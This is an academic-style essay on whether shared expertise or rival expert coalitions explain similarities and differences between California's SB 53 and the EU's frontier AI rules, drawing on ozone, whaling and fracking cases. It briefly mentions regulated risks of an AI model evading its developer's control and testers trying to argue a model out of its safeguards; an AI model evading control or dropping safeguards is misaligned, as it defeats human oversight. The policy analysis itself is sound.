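# Shared expertise, rival expert coalitions and the similarity of national AI safety rules

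## The question and the rules it concerns

Since 2023, several governments have written partly similar rules for the most capable AI models. California and the European Union, for example, both expect the companies that build such models to keep a safety framework, which is a written plan for finding and reducing severe risks in a model. But their rules differ on which risks companies must look for and which models are covered. Political science has two established accounts of how experts shape policy, one that would predict the similarities and another that would predict the differences. It is not obvious which of them, if either, fits the rules for AI.

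California's statute, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers only catastrophic risks. A risk counts if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

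The European list is broader. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, summarises it as four risks that developers must always assess: the same classes of weapon, loss of control, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole among the types to consider. The EU's legal definition of "systemic risk" sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss.

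California sets its threshold for models at 10^26 training operations, and the EU sets its threshold at 10^25. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI texts by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a rough idea of the effect of this tenfold difference. According to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, three models were above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds. Both numbers are probably too low, because Epoch cannot count models whose training compute it has not estimated.

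"Require" also means something slightly different in each place. In California, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a framework or fails to follow its own. In the EU, the AI Act obliges developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are statutory, but the framework comes from a Code of Practice that companies may choose to sign to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

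### What the laws count and what developers test

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its day. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, debug software and answer a chemistry question. "Frontier" is harder to define, because the frontier moves and because capability is difficult to measure before a model exists. Lawmakers therefore use a stand-in, the amount of calculation used in training, the process that adjusts a model's internal settings to fit a large body of data. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains the European figure as a way to capture the most advanced models. SB 53 suggests one reason for using this stand-in. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definition, it has to consider whether a company could tell before training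 begins that the law will apply, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

A compute threshold is a legal cut-off on that amount. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication, and the law counts all of them from the start of training to the end. The threshold depends on this total and not on speed, although people easily confuse the two (CSIS itself expands FLOPs as operations "per second"). A data centre that performs 10^19 operations every second would reach the EU line of 10^25 after about twelve days of training and California's line after about 116 days. California's total also includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds later, so a model can cross the line after its first training run is over.

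Both the EU and California can revise their thresholds, but the EU's rules are more flexible. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission may amend the threshold as technology changes, and it may designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. California's department can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature would have to enact.

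The central part of a safety framework is a set of conditional promises. A developer names a capability that would worry it, such as the ability to guide a person with little training through producing a dangerous pathogen, and writes down the safeguards it will put in place if one of its models reaches that capability. SB 53 calls for large developers to describe these thresholds and the measures attached to them. The European Code calls for risk tiers, a justification for each, and an estimate of when the developer will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

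Developers test whether a model has reached that point through model evaluation, which uses structured tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Testers may set it hacking exercises, question it about laboratory methods, or try to argue it out of its safeguards. The results depend on how well the tests are designed, since a model may fail a hacking exercise because the testers set it up badly. Samwald and colleagues ask for results that are accurate within the test setting, a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible by other researchers. The argument about shared expertise depends a good deal on whether experts agree on when a test meets those standards.

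### Two accounts of what experts do

The political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging knowledge and a policy aim. According to the epistemic-community account, the knowledge these experts share moves governments towards similar policies. On this account, California and the EU would have similar AI rules because they consulted the same researchers and reports. There is at least some evidence of such a link. CSIS points out that Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, co-wrote the expert report that preceded California's law and was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the European Code.

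The coalition account, which goes back to Paul Sabatier and his colleagues, treats experts as participants in political contests. An advocacy coalition is a group of officials, experts, firms and campaigners who share core policy beliefs and coordinate to turn them into policy. The account claims that policy in each jurisdiction reflects the beliefs of the coalition that prevails there. On this view, the European list of risks would be longer than the Californian one because people who worry about rights and manipulation as well as mass casualties succeeded in Brussels, while a different alliance prevailed in Sacramento.

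The influence of experts might explain the similarities between the two sets of rules, the differences, both or neither. According to the opening findings of SB 53, the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. If lawmakers in both places wrote down what the same few companies were already doing, the laws would be similar even without much influence from shared expertise or a winning expert coalition. CSIS leans somewhat towards this explanation, and describes a "coevolution" between governments and companies in which the same firms, academics and campaign groups take part in one process after another.

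Policy convergence means an increase in similarity over time, so the order of events also matters. Two laws can be alike on a given day without having become more alike.

### From Bletchley to the first enforcement powers

In 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. CSIS regards it as the first internationally influential document on the governance of frontier AI. Most later US state bills took their compute threshold from it, and it became a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU's AI Act, who were working on the same problem at about the same time. In the same period, governments at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park signed a declaration in favour of risk-based policies.

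In May 2024, in connection with the next summit, in Seoul, leading AI companies (20 by CSIS's count) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were not legally binding and centred on safety frameworks. The AI Act followed within weeks. Prighter's copy of its closing provisions, *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, is dated 13 June 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*. The duties in its chapter on general-purpose models apply from a year later, 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

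California needed two attempts to pass its law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have covered operators of computing clusters as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down. AI companies had fought the bill, but Newsom's stated objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false comfort, since smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He then convened experts to develop a framework for regulation, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. The new bill drew on their report, published in June 2025.

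The texts came quickly after that. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. The Commission published the European Code of Practice on 10 July. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

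SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). CSIS gives January 2027, but the statute uses 1 January 2027 as the date from which state agencies must produce their yearly reports and reviews. Developers can already file incident reports through a portal linked from *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page of the state's emergency services office, Cal OES.

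In the United States, by contrast, President Donald Trump's second administration turned federal policy towards deregulation, and an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted release to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House briefly considered making government review compulsory before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 instead says developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing.

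The EU can now enforce its rules on frontier models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of the most advanced models, request access to test a model, require safety measures, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and have a model withdrawn. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the starting date for the duties on frontier models.

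So by the autumn of 2026 a developer of frontier models had binding duties under EU and California law, and a voluntary arrangement with the US federal government. Policymakers in all three jurisdictions had access to much the same published science.

### Why the answer matters

If shared knowledge produces shared rules, scientific assessment is a route to coordination, even between governments that distrust each other. *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), a commentary from Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, argues for this route. States define AI safety according to their own political values, and China's approach ties risk more explicitly to sovereignty, social stability and national security. The commentary argues that scientists can work across these differences because they deal in evidence and are comfortable admitting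 uncertainty. Its model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The nearest equivalent for AI in 2024 was the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from scientists in 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia.

There is some evidence of an effect, but it is thin. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a closed discussion in July 2026 thought international forums were converging on a common set of AI risks, partly because of that report's successors and a new scientific panel at the United Nations. The remarks are anonymous, they come from people already engaged in cooperation on AI, and they concern agreement about risks, which does not yet amount to agreement about rules.

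If coalitions decide, the scientific route may fail at that step. Governments could accept the same report and still legislate differently, because the groups in power want different things from it. Chatham House acknowledges this risk, warning that policymakers can co-opt or reframe independent expertise and that some scientists have political biases of their own. Priorities also differed in the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. The UN panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policies because they said doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. That may well protect the panel, but it also leaves the choice of rules to each government and whoever influences it.

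## How shared expertise is supposed to make rules alike

Many theories of international politics assume that governments know their own interests and bargain to secure them. Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, argued that governments often do not know their interests on technical problems. A minister who knows nothing about the chemistry of the upper atmosphere, for example, cannot easily tell whether banning a refrigerant would serve the country, and has to ask an expert. Haas argued that such experts can shape what governments want, and that governments which consult the same experts may come to want similar things. His article introduced a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, which Dunlop (2011), in a review of the field titled *Epistemic Communities*, still treated as the keystone of the research.

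### Which experts count

Members of an epistemic community share four things. Their values give them a reason to act on a problem, and they use their causal beliefs to work out which measures would help. They use shared validity standards to decide what counts as good evidence in their field. They also share a policy aim, which Haas presumes comes from a belief that pursuing it will improve human welfare. On the ozone layer, for example, members would want to protect public health, believe that chlorine from industrial gases destroys ozone, agree on how far to trust a model of the stratosphere, and want governments to restrict the gases.

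A group of experts must have all four to count as an epistemic community. Economists as a whole share methods and a body of knowledge but not political values, so Haas regards them as a profession, although a narrower group such as the Keynesians might be an epistemic community. Members of a campaign group share values but need not share a test for their claims about causes. Haas expects that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, and that a campaign group would not.

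This definition is demanding. Dunlop counted 638 works that cited Haas's article and found that researchers rarely identified a community by all four features. More often, they used the term loosely, for any group of experts who advise on policy. AI researchers may not meet the full definition.

### From uncertainty to similar policies

The causal logic, which Haas calls simple, begins with uncertainty. Officials are used to guessing at another government's intentions, but they cannot guess how a gas behaves ten miles above the ground or what would happen if they restricted it. The problem is harder when the success of one country's policy depends on what other countries do. Officials then need someone to describe the process and the likely consequences of acting or waiting. They do not always realize how little they know, and Haas thinks it often takes a crisis to make them seek advice.

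Experts give governments an interpretation of the problem as well as data. They explain which causes matter, how the issue connects with others and which policies would not work. This may change what a government thinks its interests are. A state that had thought of a chemical only as a profitable export might come to see it as a threat to its citizens' health.

The advice has a more lasting effect if the advisers gain official positions. Haas expects members of a successful community to take jobs in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international organisations, where their view of the problem becomes part of routine work. These institutions may keep cooperation going even after the balance of power that first supported it has changed.

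Officials whom the experts have persuaded in one country may then persuade or press officials in others, including countries where the experts have few contacts. Haas claims only that the process increases the "likelihood of convergent state behavior". A transnational network of experts may influence the form of a policy, but he accepts that how far states follow the network's preferences still depends heavily on the international distribution of power. In their conclusion to the special issue, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), Emanuel Adler and Haas suggest that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices that experts have helped to create.

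As an explanation of similar rules, the argument needs four premises:

1. Experts agree about what causes a problem and what would reduce it.
2. Officials are uncertain about the problem and listen to these experts.
3. The same advice reaches officials in several states.
4. Knowledge settles the choice of policy.

If all four are true, those states should choose similar policies. Haas claims only that this is more likely, because he thinks experts can narrow the options and influence the decision, but officials still make it.

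### When the advice differs or officials ignore it

Haas writes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, governments have tended to resolve the issue on political rather than technical grounds. Scientists who share a faith in the scientific method may still take different sides. He is more hopeful about the longer run, in which rival groups may test their claims by common standards and reach a new consensus. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) gives cholera as an example. Scientists had disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease, and when they settled the question in the late 1890s, governments could enact international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

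Sometimes, though, the disagreement follows national borders. Dunlop studied growth hormones in farm animals and rbST, a biotechnology product that increases milk production. Expert communities in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and policymakers used the two interpretations to justify different policies. Dunlop also cites Harrison's study of dioxins from pulp mills, in which experts played a similar part. Common training may not prevent this. Mitchell and colleagues surveyed nuclear scientists in the United States and EU countries and found that the scientists' policy preferences varied with their position on the left-right spectrum and their national context.

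In these cases, experts were influential in each country, and the rules differed partly for that reason. This counts against treating expert influence as a cause of similar rules. The account predicts similar rules only if experts in different countries agree with each other.

Officials must also listen, and contributors to the 1992 issue disagreed about why they would. Some drew on organisation theory and expected officials to defer to whoever could give credible technical advice. Others expected politicians to accept advice only if it served ends they already had. Experts might then do little more than lend authority to a decision and take the blame if it went wrong. Haas replies that experts brought in for these reasons sometimes push policy in directions the politicians did not intend. That is quite possible, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether a report changed a minister's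 mind or the minister commissioned it as cover for a decision already made. The best evidence would be a record of what the minister thought beforehand.

The political scientist Ronald Krebs, whose criticism Cross discusses, doubts that leaders take much guidance from experts on the basic questions of international politics, as opposed to technical ones such as the effects of pollution. Many regulatory decisions involve both kinds of question, such as the technical question of how much chlorine reaches the stratosphere and the political question of whose factories should close.

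The requirement that the same advice reach several states is easier to meet. Conferences, journals, joint research and international organisations can all carry ideas between countries. The experts need not belong to an international network. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied an American community that developed the theory of nuclear arms control. Since nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, leaders relied on abstract models of how one might begin and how to prevent it. The US government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on the experts' ideas. These ideas also spread within the Soviet Union, and the two governments built them into the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

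Adler's case shows that a national group of experts can help to produce a common international rule. But the outcome depended heavily on one powerful government, which chose the group's ideas over rival experts' ideas and then took them into the negotiations. Adler describes the expert community itself as made up of several factions, which makes it somewhat like a coalition.

### Agreeing on the science and choosing different rules

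The premise that knowledge settles policy is the weakest of the four. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose experts convince two states that a new technology carries a 2% risk each year of an accident that would cost each of them $100 billion. Each state's expected loss is $2 billion a year. A safety rule would halve the risk to the state that adopts it, so the rule is worth $1 billion a year to either state.

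The rule brings each state $1 billion a year in benefits. In one state it costs $0.4 billion a year, for a net gain of $0.6 billion. The other state hosts the companies that develop the technology, and there the rule costs $3 billion, for a net loss of $2 billion. The first state adopts the rule and the host does not, even though officials in both agree with the experts on every scientific point.

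The result depends on the size of the risk. Halving a risk of *p* is worth half of *p* times $100 billion, so the rule pays for itself in the first state if the yearly risk is above 0.8%, and in the host if it is above 6%. Neither state would regulate below 0.8%, both would above 6%, and in between only the first would, even though both have the same knowledge. New evidence can therefore make policies less alike as well as more alike. If the experts raised their estimate from 0.5% to 2%, the first state would adopt the rule and the host still would not. If they raised it again to 8%, the rule would be worth $4 billion to each state and both would adopt it.

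Haas can reply that the calculation takes each state's interests as given, whereas his theory is about how experts change them. Experts might persuade the host that an accident would also ruin the foreign market for its companies' products, or that the companies have exaggerated the cost of compliance. If the true cost were $0.8 billion, the host would gain from the rule too. But the experts would have to agree about economics as well as the physical risk, and officials would have to trust them on both. Some questions about cost might also be matters of value, such as how much national income to give up for safety, and experts have less authority on those.

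Haas acknowledges later in his article that there are many examples of states reacting differently to the same consensual evidence, and that it is unclear how well such evidence explains or predicts what states do. He cites studies of three pesticides: aldrin and dieldrin in Britain and the United States, and alachlor in Canada and the United States. Agreement among experts can even end coordination. Efforts to negotiate international commodity arrangements collapsed when new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains. Haas concludes that expert influence leads to coordination only if the experts' causal beliefs show a need for it.

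### How the classic studies looked for influence

Haas describes his research method as straightforward but painstaking. The researcher identifies the members of a community, for instance from names that recur on delegation lists or in the bylines of background reports, and learns what they believed from interviews and from their early publications, testimony and speeches. The researcher then traces their activities, looks for effects on officials at various points, works out which other plausible policies their influence ruled out, and considers rival explanations.

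Haas recommends testing the account by comparing policy in the same country before, during and after an expert community was active, and by comparing countries where it was active with countries where it was not. If the account is right, policy should move towards the experts' view after they become active, and should move further or sooner in countries where they are active than elsewhere.

Both comparisons can overstate the experts' influence, because experts may be most active in countries whose governments already sympathise with them. Their presence is then partly a result of the policy it is meant to explain. The comparisons can also understate that influence if persuaded states go on to influence others, since policy will then change even in countries the experts never reached. A careful record of who changed position first can reduce both problems, though probably not remove them.

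Haas applied the method to the protection of the ozone layer. For *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) he drew on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has its headquarters, and on files from UNEP and the US State Department. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are industrial gases that governments agreed to restrict in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Officials had good reason to be uncertain about them. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes occur in the stratosphere, and most models included no more than about 150 of them. The projections were also very sensitive to assumptions. Projected effects on public health were 90% greater if emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

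Haas found that a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers affected the timing and strictness of the rules. Its members persuaded individuals and, in some places, captured the channels through which governments made decisions. Most important, in his view, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, and so changed the circumstances in which other governments and companies decided.

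This explains how rules became more alike, but shared knowledge is only part of the explanation. Once the United States and the largest producer had acted, another government might follow for commercial or diplomatic reasons without being more certain of the chemistry. The community's membership raises another doubt. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart that follows Haas's account, lists chemists and physicists such as Sherwood Rowland, Mario Molina and Robert Watson alongside John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the State Department. If officials who help make American policy count as members, the community's influence on that policy is not very surprising.

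Litfin (1994) interprets the same events differently in *Ozone discourses*. According to India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of the book, she argues that the power of competing branches of knowledge was the critical factor in the negotiations, and that knowledge and power act on each other. She gives an important role to "knowledge brokers", who carried the science into policy circles. On this reading, how they framed the findings helped determine what the findings seemed to require, so a researcher cannot treat the science as a fixed message that governments either accepted or ignored.

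The order of events gives Litfin some support. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits environmental lawyer Alan Miller's petition to the US Environmental Protection Agency with compelling action long before the science was certain. If Morris is right, something besides scientific consensus moved the American government, perhaps a legal duty or a willingness to act on incomplete evidence.

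Business may also have mattered. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) argues that ozone depletion was better suited to a technological solution than many other environmental problems, which gave companies a central role. A workable substitute for a gas makes banning it cheaper, and a cheap ban can suit governments whose interests would otherwise differ. The ozone case is therefore good evidence that experts can influence a common rule, but weaker evidence that they could have done so if the rule had been expensive for the countries that mattered most.

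Whaling is a case where experts can be distinguished from other groups with similar aims. In a study that Haas summarises, M. J. Peterson distinguishes cetologists, the scientists who study whales, from environmentalists and the managers of the whaling industry. Haas counts only the cetologists as an epistemic community, and credits them with framing the early debate and identifying specific policies for governments to adopt. But cetologists and environmentalists could both have wanted smaller catches, so a lower limit would not show which group had prevailed. It would be easier to tell from a decision on which they disagreed, or from a policy that changed when the scientific evidence did.

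The hardest case for the account is G. John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who helped to plan the economic order after the Second World War. Cross presents it as a success, in which experts and officials who supported Keynesian economics persuaded their governments during the negotiations that led to the Bretton Woods agreement. Haas calls it a limiting case and concludes more cautiously that the specialists could agree only in areas away from the centre of political conflict. If that holds more generally, experts will have less influence on the rules that matter most to powerful groups.

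### Cross's revision

Twenty years after the special issue, Cross found that researchers had done little to develop the idea. Most had studied a single group of scientists, which made it difficult to learn why some communities succeed and others fail. She also collected the main criticisms. Sceptics said that Haas's followers exaggerated experts' access to decision-makers, and that governments might handle uncertainty better than the experts do. They also said that experts might be pursuing their careers or their countries' interests, that experts might succeed only by bargaining as part of a political coalition, and that it was unclear which of Haas's four features best explained what experts want.

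Cross responds by treating the strength of a community as a matter of degree. Her main hypothesis is that a more cohesive community has more influence. She suggests judging cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, and whether they share professional norms and a common culture. In one of her examples, ambassadors to the EU receive instructions from their capitals and have every incentive to bargain hard, yet they tend to look for consensus and then persuade their own governments of its benefits. Senior EU military officials sometimes send a deputy to read out instructions that would break an existing consensus.

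Cross extends the concept of epistemic communities to groups of diplomats, judges and military officers, and members may work inside government. These communities don't have to wait for a crisis, because she regards uncertainty as nearly constant in international politics.

The revision makes it easier to compare one community with another, but if uncertainty is always present, it cannot explain why experts gain influence at one moment and not at another. Counting officials more freely as members also makes it harder to separate the advice from the decision. Cohesion explains influence better than it explains similarity, since a close-knit national group could just as well lead its country away from its neighbours' rules. Cohesion would have to cross borders to make rules more alike, and Cross thinks this is more likely when experts in different countries train to the same standards.

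## How rival expert coalitions are supposed to make rules differ

Haas expected governments to fall back on politics when experts split into factions, but his theory is mainly about experts who agree. The Advocacy Coalition Framework starts with disagreement. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the 1980s for problems that involve conflicting goals, technical disputes and several levels of government. Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, describe the role of science in policy as the main reason for developing it, so experts are as central to the framework as to Haas's theory.

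*Policy learning and policy change* (Moyson, Scholten and Weible, 2017) groups the two theories together as accounts of how individuals learn in a social setting. It places research on policy convergence, which studies how one government's decisions affect another's, in a different group. The coalition framework therefore needs some adapting before it can explain why rules differ between countries.

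### Subsystems, beliefs and coalitions

Sabatier and Weible assume that modern policy is so complicated that people must specialise to have any influence. A policy subsystem is the set of people and bodies that regularly try to influence one policy field in one territory, such as water policy in California. Its members include legislators, officials, interest groups, researchers, journalists and sometimes judges. Researchers find its boundaries by looking at the institutions through which its members deal with each other. Matthew Zafonte and Sabatier treated car pollution in the United States as a separate subsystem because it had its own title in the Clean Air Act, large dedicated offices in the federal and Californian agencies, and a distinct research community.

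Coalition members hold beliefs at three levels. Deep core beliefs are about general questions, such as whether liberty should come before equality. People form most of them in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply these values to a whole policy field. They cover how serious its problems are, what causes them, whose welfare counts and how far the government should intervene. People's policy core beliefs don't always match their deep core beliefs. For example, some conservatives who usually prefer markets accept much more regulation of water pollution because they think markets handle it badly. Secondary beliefs are about details, such as the rules of one programme or the condition of one site. Around Lake Tahoe, people who disagree about whether to develop or preserve the land might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes that erode.

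One of the framework's hypotheses is that coalition members will give up secondary beliefs before they admit a weakness in their policy core beliefs, which include beliefs about the causes of a problem. Haas's theory predicts that an expert whose main causal claim turns out to be wrong would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas a coalition member would probably question the findings against the claim or concede a detail.

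People who share policy core beliefs form an advocacy coalition if they also coordinate to some real extent. They may draw up a joint plan or just adjust to what their allies do. Sabatier and Weible expect two to five coalitions in most subsystems. Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, report that empirical studies regularly find one to five, and that a single coalition sometimes dominates for long periods with hardly any organised opposition.

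Edella Schlager objected that people can share beliefs without working together. Weible tested this in a dispute over marine reserves in California by asking participants which organisations they tried to coordinate with. Their answers formed clusters that matched their policy core beliefs. Interests are a harder problem, because Daniel Nohrstedt found in a study of Swedish nuclear policy that participants traded some policy core beliefs for party unity and votes. If this happens often, the winning coalition's policy may reflect its members' interests as much as their beliefs, and a researcher who reads only their public statements could mistake interests for beliefs.

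### How opponents interpret the same evidence

According to the framework, shared evidence may not produce agreement because people tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and screen out information that doesn't. Suppose an AI model fails a hacking exercise. Someone who already thinks such models are safe may take the result at face value, while someone who thinks they are dangerous may suspect that the testers set the exercise up badly. Either interpretation could be right, and each lets the person keep their original view.

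People also feel losses more strongly than gains, so they remember their defeats better than their victories. This, combined with the filtering of information, produces what Sabatier and his colleagues call the "devil shift", a tendency to see opponents as more powerful, less trustworthy and more malicious than they probably are. It makes cooperating with allies seem more urgent and talking to opponents seem pointless. This makes it harder for a coalition to learn, because the people best placed to notice its mistakes are usually outside it.

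Sabatier and Weible treat information as one of six resources that coalitions use to win. The others are formal legal authority, public opinion, supporters who will demonstrate or raise funds, money, and skilful leadership. A dominant coalition usually has more members in positions of authority than its rivals do. Experts supply arguments against opponents and help persuade officials, and coalitions often spin or distort what the experts found. A coalition with weaker evidence may therefore win if it has more allies in office, and money can help it produce its own evidence.

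### Four paths to policy change

Because policy core beliefs are stable, a programme's main features should last as long as the coalition that created it stays in power, unless a higher level of government imposes a change. Sabatier and Weible describe four ways policy can change.

Learning from experience or new information is the slowest route to policy change. It may take ten years or more, and it usually leads to minor changes because it mostly affects secondary beliefs. Shocks from outside the subsystem can cause larger changes. The Iranian revolution of 1979, for example, affected American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. Such a shock can shift money, public attention and official posts from one coalition to another, regardless of the merits of either side's evidence.

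Shocks can also come from inside the subsystem, as when an oil spill off Santa Barbara discredited existing petroleum policy. Internal shocks have an extra effect because they seem to show that the dominant coalition was wrong. Its members begin to doubt their policy core beliefs, and the minority becomes more confident. But a shock does not change policy unless somebody exploits it.

The remaining path is a negotiated agreement between coalitions that have fought for years, as happened at Lake Tahoe in the 1980s. It usually requires a "hurting stalemate", in which every side finds the status quo unacceptable. Sabatier and Weible also recommend including all significant groups, appointing a neutral chair, deciding by consensus and taking funds from members of different coalitions. The same people need to attend perhaps half a dozen meetings over a year or so, since trust depends on personal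 relationships. A substantial part of the dispute must also be about facts, so Sabatier and Weible regard abortion as unsuitable for negotiation because the disagreement is mainly about values.

Rival coalitions can learn from each other if both have enough technical skill to debate the evidence and the conflict between them is moderate. People pay little attention to a mild conflict, while a fierce one makes them defend their positions. A prestigious forum with strong professional norms helps, as do accepted theories and quantitative data. Learning is easier on natural problems than on social ones because researchers can run more controlled experiments, and because natural systems, unlike people, don't act strategically to influence the result. Even if neither coalition changes its mind, new evidence may persuade policy brokers, who mainly want to keep conflict within bounds and find a reasonable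 compromise.

The evidence for these hypotheses is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt summarise a review of earlier applications, in which learning within a coalition tended to reinforce its members' existing beliefs and the results on learning between coalitions were inconsistent. A study of Danish pharmacy policy found that opponents learned from each other about policy core beliefs, which the framework's founders did not expect. Where the conditions for learning hold, coalition theorists would predict much the same as Haas. The two accounts differ most over problems that lack agreed measurements and conflicts that are already bitter.

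### From one country to several

All of this is about one subsystem at a time. If a coalition that favours strict rules dominates in one country, the framework helps to explain why that country has strict rules and why they last, but it gives no reason to expect a different coalition to dominate in a neighbouring country. Sabatier and Weible list at least 54 applications of the framework since their previous count of 1998–1999, and only four of these were global or compared several countries. Their list is old now, but Cairney, Fischer and Ingold (2018), in *Fracking in the UK and Switzerland*, still described comparisons that take national institutions into account as rare.

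To predict different rules, the coalition account needs two further premises:

1. Different coalitions win in different countries.
2. Political institutions differ in which coalition they favour.

The second premise supports the first. Sabatier and Weible compare political systems by how much agreement a major change requires and how open the system is to outsiders. The United States has many bodies that can block a reform and many places to lobby. Britain concentrates decisions in a government that can act with the support of a minority of voters. In countries such as Switzerland and Austria, strong norms of consensus push coalitions towards compromise. Authoritarian systems usually restrict participation and are ruled by a minority.

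These differences do not consistently favour strict or lenient rules. Heinmiller (2023), in *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change*, found that a coalition defending existing policy can effectively block major change when it controls a veto player, meaning someone who must agree to the change. This power helps opponents of regulation where there are no rules yet, and supporters of strict rules once those rules are in force. The same institution can therefore favour different sides in two countries because one of them legislated earlier.

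A simple calculation shows how much depends on the two premises. Suppose that in each of two countries a protective coalition wants strict rules and a permissive coalition does not. The protective coalition wins with probability *p* in each country, and the result in one has no effect on the other. Both countries adopt strict rules with probability *p*², and neither does with probability (1 − *p*)². Their policies therefore match with probability

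*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If the two coalitions are equally likely to win, *p* is 0.5 and the chance of a match is also 0.5. If the protective coalition wins nine times out of ten, the chance of a match is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. The experts may disagree just as bitterly in either case, so rules can be similar even where expertise is contested, provided that the same side usually wins.

Now let the protective coalition's chances differ, with probability *p* in one country and *q* in the other. The chance of a match becomes *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is the same as

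½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½).

The probability that the two policies match is below one half only if *p* and *q* are on opposite sides of one half. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, the policies match only 18% of the time. But if both countries lean the same way, even slightly, their policies are more likely to match than to differ. Rival coalitions alone are therefore not enough to make different rules likely, and the coalition account also needs a reason why the countries would lean in opposite directions.

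With more countries, full agreement becomes less likely. Six independent contests would all end the same way about 3% of the time if *p* were 0.5 in each, and about 53% if it were 0.9. Real contests are not independent. The same companies and campaign groups may lobby in several capitals, and one country may copy another's law, both of which make a match more likely. A government might also hold back from regulating to attract companies from a neighbour that has regulated, which would make a match less likely.

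The calculation also assumes that the winner gets everything it wants. Cairney and colleagues found a less clear-cut result when they compared policy on hydraulic fracturing (fracking), a method of extracting gas from shale, in the United Kingdom and three Swiss cantons. They surveyed organisations in each place and sorted them into coalitions. In the UK, 25 organisations, including the main government bodies, favoured exploring the commercial potential of fracking, and 6 opposed it. In the canton of Neuchâtel, 4 favoured exploration and 25 opposed fracking. The opponents were also the larger group in Bern and Vaud.

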